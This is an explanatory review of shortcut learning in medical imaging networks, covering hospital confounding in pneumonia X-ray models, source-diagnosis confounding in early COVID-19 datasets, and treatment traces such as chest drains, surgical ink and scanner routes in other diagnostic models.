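The published numbers suggest that the pooled network's 0.931 came largely from comparisons between patients from different hospitals. These make up about three quarters of the sick-healthy pairs in the pool, nearly always with a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from NIH. The network must have ranked roughly 98% of these mixed pairs correctly to reach 0.931. It ranked 80.5% of pairs correctly within Mount Sinai and 73.3% within NIH. The single-hospital networks ranked 80.2% and 75.0% correctly when tested on their own hospitals' patients,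 so pooling the data barely changed how well the network ranked patients within either hospital.

The AUC of 0.931 was therefore misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the data. At a threshold that catches 95% of pneumonia cases, the network's specificity was 70.6% on the pooled test set. When the researchers set the threshold separately for each hospital, specificity was 45.1% at Mount Sinai and 23.4% at NIH.

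This changes the meaning of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana. The score of 0.815 was the best any of the three networks achieved there, and it was slightly higher than the pooled network's scores within Mount Sinai and within NIH. The pooled network therefore ranked patients no worse at Indiana than within either of those hospitals. The failure was mainly in the internal estimate, and training on a second hospital may even have helped. The evidence for a benefit is thin, because the confidence intervals at Indiana overlap widely (0.745 to 0.885 for the pooled network, 0.674 to 0.838 for the Mount Sinai one) and the study does not report a test of the difference.

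Even the best score at Indiana was poor for a screening tool. At the threshold for 95% sensitivity, the pooled network flagged 38 of the 39 patients with pneumonia, but it also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without it.

Adding the Indiana images to the pooled test set would have hidden the problem, because the network's AUC on all three hospitals together was 0.934, slightly higher than without Indiana. The problem appears only when developers report a separate AUC for each hospital.

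### Changing the prevalence on purpose

The trivial model shows how much a network could gain by recognising the hospital, but not whether the pooled network did so. To test this, Zech and colleagues drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. Pneumonia prevalence was 5% in every cohort and the same for men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each cohort and tested it on new patients from both hospitals and on the Indiana images.

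| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about equally well on the internal and Indiana tests (p = 0.88). As the gap in prevalence widened, the internal AUC rose and the AUC at Indiana fell, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia.

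The experiment supports a causal reading because the researchers set the prevalence at each hospital themselves. In the original data, Mount Sinai also differs from NIH in patients' ages, labels and machines, and any of these might explain a high internal score. In the experiment, the hospitals, the number of patients and the overall prevalence stayed the same, yet the internal AUC rose by as much as 0.160. It also rose when NIH had more pneumonia, so the rise cannot be due simply to pneumonia being easier to see on Mount Sinai's X-rays.

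It is less certain that the shortcut caused the lower scores at Indiana. The study tested whether each network's internal score differed from its Indiana score, but not whether the Indiana scores differed from one another. The confidence intervals for the lowest and highest Indiana scores overlap (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819). Also, in the most skewed cohorts, 99% of the pneumonia cases came from one hospital, so the network had very few examples of how the disease looks on other equipment, and that alone could make it worse at a third hospital.

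Later studies make it more plausible that networks rely on the hospital. *When More is Less* examined the 47 settings in which adding a second hospital had lowered worst-group accuracy. A network that uses the hospital as a shortcut should become more accurate on sick patients from the high-prevalence hospital and healthy patients from the low-prevalence one, and less accurate on everyone else. This happened in 37 of the 47 settings, whereas better use of real signs of disease should not lower accuracy for any group.

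Pneumonia was among the conditions for which adding a second hospital's data hurt detection most. An enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) almost always became easier to detect with the added data, even though its prevalence also varied a lot between hospitals. The researchers suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network relies less on clues about which hospital an X-ray came from. Balancing the prevalence improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 settings, but the balanced mixture also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those.

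*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) changed the network instead of the data. The researchers trained a pneumonia classifier so that its output did not depend on the view position, which is whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. Portable machines, often used for sicker patients, usually take the front-to-back view, so the view position also indicates how ill the patient is. The altered classifier did better than a standard one at outside hospitals, as expected if the standard one relied on such cues.

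### How the network recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital system that had produced an X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (over 99.9% in both cases), and for 95.6% of those from Indiana.

One clue to an X-ray's source was the small metal token that radiology technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. The token's appearance often depends on the hospital. But the network could also identify the hospital without it. The network's last convolutional layer divides the image into a grid of 49 regions, and the researchers calculated a separate prediction from each. On 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 regions per image each yielded a probability of at least 95% for NIH, and every image had at least 21 such regions. The researchers suspect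 that the network detected subtle differences in how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its images.

Neighbouring regions in such a grid overlap, so this analysis cannot show exactly where in the image the information is. A later experiment in *When More is Less* gives a clearer answer because it used only a square of 8 by 8 pixels from the centre of each X-ray, far from any token in the corner. A network trained on these squares correctly identified which of four public datasets they came from 73.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It distinguished two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy.

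The same study examined networks trained only to detect disease. A simple linear classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the networks' internal representations, even for hospitals that had supplied no training images. The same representations gave 70% to 80% accuracy on disease. The networks therefore encoded the hospital, though not all of them necessarily used that information to detect disease.

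Newer experiments confirm that models can easily recognise which dataset an X-ray came from. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained a larger DenseNet to do this for four widely used collections, and its performance was nearly perfect for all four. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) applied "Name That Dataset!", a 2011 test designed for ordinary photographs, to chest X-rays and found dataset bias with several kinds of network, even in carefully curated collections. Some of the differences between datasets may come from how each institution prepared its images for release, and those differences might not appear when a hospital runs a model on its own X-rays.

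Zech and colleagues found that a network could also tell where within Mount Sinai a portable X-ray was taken. It separated inpatient ward images from emergency department images without an error in 6,254 test images. The researchers worked out why only after going through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text on them.

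Pneumonia was also more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model built for this one hospital could use the make of scanner as a shortcut. This would help the model much less than recognizing the hospital does in the pooled data. The odds of pneumonia were about 1.4 times as high on the wards as in the emergency department, but about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH. The study did not test whether the pneumonia network used the difference between departments.

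Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that raised or lowered a prediction, suggest that networks trained on a single source also use cues outside the lungs. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes an NIH X-ray with signs of pneumonia in the lower right lung. The network put the risk of pneumonia at 5%, which was higher than its estimate for about 97% of the images in the dataset, so in relative terms it was right. But the lower edges of the picture raised the score most, while the most suspicious parts of the lung lowered it. On another X-ray, the word "PORTABLE" in the corner raised the predicted risk of pneumonia. These are a few selected images, and Zech and colleagues call heatmaps inexact.

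### Limits of the study

The external test of the pooled network included only 39 X-rays with pneumonia. The Mount Sinai network's confidence interval at Indiana includes both a drop of 0.13 from its internal AUC and a small gain. The two comparisons without a significant drop are therefore weak evidence that those networks transferred well.

Differences between the three labelling procedures may also explain part of any drop. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they could not determine which other factors contributed to the differences between hospitals. They did not fix an analysis plan in advance, and they planned the work on site recognition after seeing how the pneumonia networks performed.

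Their July 2018 preprint had a more causal title, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. It warned that testing a network on data from the hospitals that supplied its training data may overstate how well it will work in practice. The evidence for this warning is stronger than any single result from Indiana, because the gap between the pooled score and the scores within each hospital was measured on 30,450 test images.

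### Later tests at other hospitals

Other radiology models also tend to lose accuracy at new hospitals, though usually not by much. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared the internal and external scores of 86 published algorithms. The external score was lower for 81% of them. If the two scores differed only by chance, it would have been lower for about half. The drop was at least 0.05 for 49% of the algorithms and at least 0.10 for 24%. Yu and colleagues found no association between the size of the drop and any of the study characteristics they examined.

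Another systematic review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could compare the two scores in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the changes ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The drop was 10% or less in 60 of the studies.

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies published between January 2022 and June 2025. Only six met their criteria, all on CT or MRI scans, so the review does not cover X-rays. The median drop in AUC was about 0.03. Changes in specificity were less consistent. It rose in two studies, but for a program that detects neck fractures it fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients. That program's sensitivity hardly changed, so a hospital that checked only for missed fractures would not have noticed the rise in false positives.

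These averages combine all the possible causes of a drop. Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025) separate some of them in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*. They took a DenseNet-121 trained on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays from inpatients at a Boston hospital, and tested it on 259,361 X-rays of outpatients from the US Veterans Health Administration in Boston. Men made up 93% of the veterans and 52% of the MIMIC patients.

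The network handled the change well. Its AUC for pneumonia was 0.713 on held-out MIMIC patients and 0.683 on the veterans, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.34). AUC dropped significantly for only two of the 14 labels. It fell from 0.727 to 0.519 for a widened central shadow of the heart and great vessels, and from 0.876 to 0.793 for support devices such as tubes. The paper concludes that domain shift had a "significant impact", which is hard to reconcile with its results for most labels. However, the held-out MIMIC set had only 293 patients, so the study could easily have missed small drops.

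For pneumonia, changing the labelling program affected the network's AUC more than changing the hospital did. The comparison above used labels from CheXpert, which applies handwritten rules to radiologists' reports. Chandrashekar and colleagues then relabelled the veterans' reports with CheXbert, a newer program based on a language model. The number of positive pneumonia labels fell from 11,533 to 6,306, and the AUC of the same network on the same X-rays rose from 0.683 to 0.755. This rise of 0.072 is more than twice the gap between the two hospitals.

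For all but two of the 14 labels, the network's AUC on the veterans' X-rays was lower for 2020 to 2022 than for earlier years. The pandemic may have contributed, and so may the age of the training data, which dates from 2011 to 2016, but the study cannot separate their effects. The results of an external test can therefore go out of date, even if the test was done at the hospital where the network will be used.

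## COVID-19 on chest X-rays

In the pneumonia data from three hospital systems, an X-ray's origin was strong but not conclusive evidence about the diagnosis, because Mount Sinai had patients without pneumonia and NIH had some with it. Many datasets from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic had no such overlap. Few X-rays of infected patients were public, and archives from before the outbreak contained none. Developers therefore took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any feature that distinguished the two collections also revealed the diagnosis.

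### When source and diagnosis coincide

Many of the positive images came from a public GitHub repository of X-rays collected from figures in scientific papers and from other web pages. Developers took negative images from older collections, such as the one from NIH. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers on COVID-19 imaging models in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* and found that 16 had used a set of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as controls. Nearly all the COVID-19 patients were adults, so a network could do well by telling adults from children.

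Other developers merged public collections without noticing that one already contained another, which can put the same image in both the training and test sets. Roberts and colleagues call the merged collections "Frankenstein datasets". One paper in their review claimed external validation on a collection that included both of the paper's training sets.

The review also describes an experiment by Maguolo and Nanni, who removed the lungs from the X-rays. Networks could still identify which collection an image came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and nearly 1, and could predict COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

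In the log-odds formula from the two-hospital example, a source with only sick patients has infinite prior odds of disease, and a source with only healthy patients has prior odds of zero. A network that recognises the source can therefore bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero without using any evidence from the lungs.

The usual corrections need some overlap in diagnoses between the sources. Developers cannot balance prevalence by giving more weight to sick patients from the negative source, because there are none. Source-invariant training makes a network's internal representation uninformative about where an image came from, but when source and diagnosis coincide, this also removes all information about the diagnosis. A milder requirement, which Yi and colleagues used in their proof, is that the output should not depend on the source among patients with the same label. But here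 all patients with the same label come from the same source, so every network meets this requirement on the training data, including one that relies only on a printed marker.

Developers can still control for a particular feature, such as the view position, if both sources contain both versions of it. But they need a record of that feature for each image, which public collections often lack.

### Two datasets and two large drops

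DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined what networks learn from such data by training and testing them on two datasets. Their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, but the figures here come from the 2020 preprint.

| Dataset | Negative images | Positive images |
|---|---|---|
| NIH–GitHub | NIH, one US hospital: 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients | GitHub repository: 408 X-rays from 262 patients |
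| Valencia | PadChest, one hospital in Valencia, Spain: 96,270 X-rays from 63,939 patients | BIMCV-COVID-19+, several hospitals in the same region: 1,596 X-rays from 1,015 patients |

The NIH–GitHub dataset was designed to resemble the datasets used to train the best-known COVID-19 models. The Valencia dataset was meant to be closer to ideal, since both groups of images came from one region and were published by the same research team.

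The network was again a DenseNet-121 pre-trained on ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained it for 30 passes through the data and kept the version with the highest AUC on held-out images from the same dataset. This is normal practice, but when source and diagnosis coincide, it also favours the version that best recognises the source.

| Trained on | Internal AUC | AUC on the other dataset |
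|---|---|---|
| NIH–GitHub | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The NIH–GitHub network lost 47% of its performance above 0.5, and the Valencia network lost 60%. A 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, where the researchers work, overstates the drop by reporting that accuracy fell by half. The NIH–GitHub network's internal score is also based on few cases, because the researchers set aside only 10% of the GitHub images, about 40 X-rays, for testing.

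The external scores varied much more between repeated training runs than the internal scores (standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05, compared with 0.006 and 0.003). D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in retinal photographs, although each run in the COVID-19 study also used a new random split of the data. According to Physics World, the COVID-19 team eventually created and audited hundreds of slightly different models.

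DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Valencia data to offer fewer shortcuts. They conclude from the result that confounding can be severe even among hospitals in one region. That is true, but source and diagnosis coincided in Valencia too, because the positive and negative images came from separate collections that covered different periods and hospitals. The front-to-back view, common for sicker patients, made up 58.1% of the positive images and 4.7% of the negative ones. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when the same hospitals supply both groups over the same period.

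Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found an even larger drop in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained networks to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, using three collections of X-rays for each. They avoided images taken from publications and cropped each X-ray to the area around the lungs, which removes most of the markers in the corners. A network trained on German COVID-19 images and NIH pneumonia images had an AUC of 1.00 on new patients from those two sources, but 0.38, worse than guessing, on patients from other sources. When both classes of training images came from Valencia, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

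Ben Ahmed and colleagues then trained the NIH–German network further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, a US collection. Its accuracy on those two sources improved, and they suggest that the extra training helped it ignore irrelevant features. But each class of new images again came from a single source, so the network may simply have learned to tell Spanish images from American ones. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the network uses medically relevant features.

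### Other explanations for the drop

Because a network with millions of weights might be unusually prone to learning shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues repeated the experiment with two simpler models. One was AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and the other was a logistic regression that could only reweight 1,024 features from a network trained on everyday photographs. Neither narrowed the gap between internal and external scores. Training on a single label instead of 15 (COVID-19 and the 14 findings in the NIH data) did not narrow it either.

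The label could also have meant different things in the two datasets. Images in scientific papers tend to show visible disease, but the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. An infected patient can have a normal X-ray, and a network that had correctly learned the visible signs would miss that patient. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

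They conclude that spurious correlations are the best remaining explanation, but these checks don't rule out the effect of differences in quality between images cropped from publications and hospital originals. A network that had learned only real signs of disease could still fail to recognise those signs in a different kind of image. Examining what changes the networks' predictions gives better evidence of shortcuts.

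### Heatmaps, generated images and direct edits

DeGrave and colleagues began with saliency maps, which are heatmaps with a score for each pixel. Their method, Expected Gradients, compares an X-ray x with many reference images x′, in this case COVID-negative X-rays from the training set. The score for pixel i is

φ_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i]

Here f is the network's output, and α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the reference image is blended towards the real X-ray. The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to the pixel in the blended image, and E is the average over reference images and values of α. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the references and that difference changes the prediction.

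The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers (which label the left or right side), arrows that appeared only in the GitHub images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners. Radiologists do not routinely look for COVID-19 in these regions outside the lungs.

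Next, the researchers trained generative adversarial networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the reverse. One network alters the images while another is trained to tell the results from real images of the target class, and each improves against the other. An extra penalty applies when converting an image and then converting it back fails to restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as expected with real disease, but also different markers and brightness at the borders.

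These changes show how the two groups of images differ, but a diagnostic network may not rely on those differences. When DeGrave and colleagues gave the altered images to their diagnostic networks, the predictions reliably switched to the other class. Because the lungs and the markers had changed together, this test could not show how much each contributed to the switch.

The researchers tested the effect of laterality markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray and leaving the rest of both images alone. For the negative X-ray, the log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to about 50%. For the positive X-ray, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, still a probability of almost 99%, so the network must also have used other features, in the lungs or elsewhere in the image.

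As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did (p = 0.001), and only about four raised the negative image's score as much (p = 0.005). They also moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where shoulders tend to appear in positive images. This raised the log odds from −11.24 to −4.77, more than nearly all random patches did.

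The edits therefore show that predictions relied on the markers, not just that the model encoded them. However, the p-values come from comparing patches within particular X-rays, so they do not measure how many patients' predictions depended on a marker.

### Shortcuts that survive an external test

DeGrave and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that would still work at an outside hospital. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the view position from the X-ray. When tested on the dataset they weren't trained on, these networks all had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher, so a COVID-19 network could recognise either feature at a new hospital. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network that relied on sex would keep part of its accuracy there without detecting any disease. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both datasets.

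The team infers that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, and shortcuts that work in both datasets probably account for some of the rest. The inference is plausible, but no experiment in the paper measured how much of the performance came from the lungs.

The NIH–GitHub network's external AUC of 0.76 on the Valencia data is weak evidence that it detects COVID-19, because a rule based only on view position would score slightly higher. Calling every front-to-back X-ray positive and every other X-ray negative would give an AUC of about 0.77. The network probably did not use this rule, because the front-to-back view was less common in the GitHub images than in the NIH images (26% against 40%).

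Ben Ahmed and colleagues also suspect that some shortcuts carry over. On COVID-19 images from Arkansas, a network trained on Spanish positives classified 88% correctly, and one trained on German positives classified 68% correctly. But all of the Arkansas patients had COVID-19, so a network that called more images positive would also have scored higher.

### Can explanation methods find the shortcuts?

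DeGrave and colleagues recommend that developers apply explanation methods, in addition to external tests, before any clinical use. In their study, the maps led them to the markers and the shoulders. A person can see both in a definite place on the image and recognise them as irrelevant.

Other shortcuts affect the whole image. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. Because contrast and sharpness affect the lungs as much as the rest of the image, a network that relied on them could produce a heatmap centred on the lungs, which would probably reassure a doctor.

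Heatmaps can look plausible even when a classifier is affected by dataset bias. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux isolated the lungs before classifying the X-rays. Their heatmaps matched areas that radiologists considered important, but their experiments still revealed bias from the choice of database. Ben Ahmed and colleagues used another heatmap method, Grad-CAM, to check whether their retrained network relied on shortcuts, and the results were inconclusive.

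The number of maps examined also matters. Janizek, one of the COVID-19 researchers, told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only after looking at many.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replace this inspection with a statistical test called OSCAR. To test whether a network uses a patient's sex as a shortcut, they train a second network to predict sex and a third to predict the disease from balanced data, in which the disease is equally common in men and women. They divide the images into regions, rank the regions by their influence on each network, and combine the rankings across the test set. The original network may be using sex if its ranking resembles the sex network's more closely than expected from the balanced network's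 ranking.

On chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of celebrities, the correlations were stable across repeated training runs and changed with the strength of the link between the attribute and the label in the training data. The method can detect shortcuts that people cannot see, but someone must name the suspected attribute, and it must be recorded for every patient. The evidence is correlational, so an edit would still be needed to confirm that a model relies on the attribute. The method could not have tested whether the source was a shortcut in the early COVID-19 datasets, because no balanced training set can be drawn from data in which every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another.

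A cruder check, which doesn't require a suspected attribute, is to remove the organ where the disease would appear and test whether the network can still make the diagnosis. Mahmood, Shrestha and colleagues (2021) did this for pancreatic cancer on CT scans in *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems*. Their 82 normal scans came from Philips and Siemens machines and their 82 cancer scans from General Electric machines, so source and diagnosis coincided here as well.

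Mahmood and colleagues ran a stricter test using images with almost no anatomy. They subtracted each slice of a scan from the next, which cancels most of the body and leaves the noise, and then kept small patches without visible structure. A network that can separate cancer patients from healthy ones using these patches must be relying on how the scanner produced the image. They conclude that their system appeared to perform well in many settings but was using spurious correlations.

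Checking whether a network can still detect disease once the organ is removed from the images doesn't require judging whether a heatmap looks sensible. It would have exposed the problem with the COVID-19 datasets, as Maguolo and Nanni's images without lungs did. If the network can no longer detect disease, that is weaker evidence that it was using the right features, because it may have been relying on the scanner's contrast within the organ. If it still can, the reason may be legitimate, since a tumour can distort the surrounding tissue. Mahmood and colleagues therefore removed the whole pancreas and not just the tumour.

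As another simple check, Roberts and colleagues suggest running the model on X-rays taken before the pandemic. Every positive result for COVID-19 on these X-rays is a false alarm.

### The wider literature, and whether patients were affected

These weaknesses were widespread. Roberts and colleagues searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 and found 2,212. They selected 415 that seemed relevant from their titles and abstracts, kept 319 after reading the full texts, and reviewed in detail the 61 that described their methods well enough (62 in the version published in 2021). They judged that none of the models in the 61 papers was of potential clinical use.

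The reviewers excluded the other 258 full papers for poor documentation, so that verdict does not cover them. They note that some were high-quality papers in leading journals. Of the 61 papers that remained, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, such as the choice of patients or the analysis, and the risk in the other seven was unclear. Forty-seven of the 61 reported only an internal test. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of these was the paper whose model was inadvertently tested on its own training data.

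A review by Wynants and colleagues, cited in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, covered COVID-19 prediction models of all kinds and similarly found most of them poorly reported and at high risk of bias. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) retested published models on data from several hospitals. The results contradicted the AUCs above 0.90 that many of the original papers had reported.

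DeGrave and colleagues propose collecting and processing training images in the same way as the images the system will be used on. They also suggest training models to predict the severity of visible disease instead of whether the patient is infected. Severity varies among patients from the same source, so a model can't determine it from the source alone.

There is little sign that these models influenced patients' treatment. The Allen School article reports evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the early networks, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", though he acknowledged that complete information was unavailable. Doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and he expected fear of liability to keep hospitals from relying on a barely tested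 system.

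## Chest drains, skin ink and scanner type: signs of care mistaken for signs of disease

Most of the shortcuts in the COVID-19 data came from how developers assembled the datasets, but ordinary medical care creates shortcuts too. Doctors who suspect or treat a disease leave traces in the patient's images and records, such as a chest tube or an order marked urgent, and a network can use these traces to predict the diagnosis. Most hospitals treat a given disease in much the same way, so the same traces appear at other hospitals. A model that relies on them can therefore pass an external test, as a COVID-19 network could by recognising the view position, and still miss the disease in patients who have not yet received that care.

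### Chest drains on X-rays of collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air escape. The tube is easy to see on the patient's later X-rays, many of which are still labeled "pneumothorax". A model trained on these X-rays can get many cases right by detecting tubes. But it would be most useful for patients whom doctors haven't yet diagnosed, and these patients don't have a tube for it to detect.

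In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a reproduction of CheXNet on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were on X-rays without a chest drain. He then labelled the test images for drains, which let the team score the network separately on images with and without them.

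| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The network did worst on patients with untreated pneumothoraces, which are life-threatening, whereas treated ones are usually benign. This weakness was not visible in the overall AUC of 0.87, which matched the published result for CheXNet.

An average can hide such a gap. If a network caught 95% of the pneumothoraces with drains and 55% of those without, its overall sensitivity would be 87%, because four in five cases have drains. It would also be 87% at another hospital with the same share of drains.

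The PPV figures probably exaggerate the gap, because pneumothorax is likely rarer among the X-rays without drains. AUC does not depend on prevalence, but the three AUCs are not quite consistent. If the researchers had compared both groups with the same healthy X-rays, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77, or about 0.91. They also did not erase the drains to see whether the predictions changed. Patients who get a drain may have more air in the chest, which is easier to see, so part of the gap might remain without the drains.

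*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Murali and colleagues as evidence of the lower accuracy on untreated patients. It also cites a 2024 study by Olesen and colleagues, in which networks used ECG cables as a sign of atelectasis, the deflation of part of a lung. Staff attach these cables to monitor a patient's heart, and monitored patients are often ill and bedridden, which probably explains the link. A network that relies on the cables would be more likely to miss atelectasis in a patient without them.

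### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for a dataset containing subgroups that its labels do not distinguish but that affect how well a model works. A model can do badly on a subgroup because it relies on a shortcut, but also because the subgroup is rare, its labels are unreliable or its visible signs are subtle.

There were also examples in two other datasets. A network developed in Adelaide to find hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical fractures, a less common type. On MURA, a public collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", a network had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, partly because only 60% of the images with joint disease were labelled abnormal. The AUC for metal implants, another sign of treatment,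 was 0.98, although few images contained them.

The team doubts that the performance gap on MURA would harm anyone, because degenerative joint disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. The harm from poor performance on a subgroup depends on what happens to the patients the model misses.

### Surgical ink beside moles

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a surgical ink, before removing it, and the ink shows in photographs of the marked mole. Marked moles look more suspicious than others and a larger share of them are melanomas, so ink becomes evidence of cancer in any training set that includes these photographs.

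Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin), and each set showed 130 moles or melanomas. Surgical ink on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores and significantly lowered its specificity, as the medical news site Healio reported in *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

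These false alarms harm people with benign moles and ink on their skin, who may have unnecessary operations as a result. A network that has learned to associate ink with melanoma might also miss melanomas without ink, but a rise in false positives does not show that.

Whether ink misleads a model depends on which patients the model has to tell apart. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that separates melanomas that have spread into deeper skin from those that have not. Its developers kept photographs with surgical markings and considered the ink less of a problem because every lesion in their data needed removal and none was benign. But they acknowledged that doctors might mark thicker melanomas more often, which would make ink a cue for this task too.

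### Hip fractures and the patient's route through the hospital

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied cues that are harder to see than a drain or an ink mark. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. For each X-ray they had five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, including the department, the scanner, the priority of the order and the delay before a radiologist read the image.

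Models could predict all of these variables from the X-ray to some degree. They distinguished the two most common scanners with an AUC of 1.00, and detected priority orders with an AUC of 0.79 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model given only the hospital variables known when the image was taken predicted fractures better, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve it (p = 0.97).

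To find out whether the image model detected fractures or only the circumstances around them, the researchers built several smaller test sets. Each contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and about as many without. They chose the X-rays without fractures at random for the first set, and for each later set chose ones that resembled the fracture cases in more respects.

| X-rays without fractures matched on | AUC | False alarms |
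|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 | 49 of 209 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 | 68 of 198 |
| All patient variables | 0.67 | 95 of 209 |
| Patient and hospital variables | 0.52 | 128 of 204 |

The false-alarm counts come from the 2018 preprint by Badgeley and colleagues. The model caught about three quarters of the fractures in every set because the fracture images did not change. But when the patients without fractures had the same symptoms and had been through the same departments and scanners, it wrongly flagged most of them. With everything matched, it was no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58).

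The link between fractures and scanners probably starts with the patient's symptoms. Someone who has fallen and may have broken a hip gets an urgent order and goes to a particular department with its own scanner, which leaves identifiable traces in the image. When the team matched patients on symptoms as well as age and sex, fractures became equally common on the two busiest scanners, which suggests that staff had been choosing between them based on patients' symptoms.

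Such a model is likely to miss a fracture in a patient who arrives by an unusual route, such as an outpatient with no recorded fall. The doctor is also less likely to suspect a fracture in that patient, so the model would tend to miss the same fractures as the doctor. Badgeley and colleagues describe hip fractures as the most commonly missed diagnosis on pelvic X-rays, and delayed diagnosis leads to worse outcomes.

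Matching on age and sex alone barely changed the AUC. Public datasets usually record these two variables, and a developer who had checked only them would have concluded that the model was sound.

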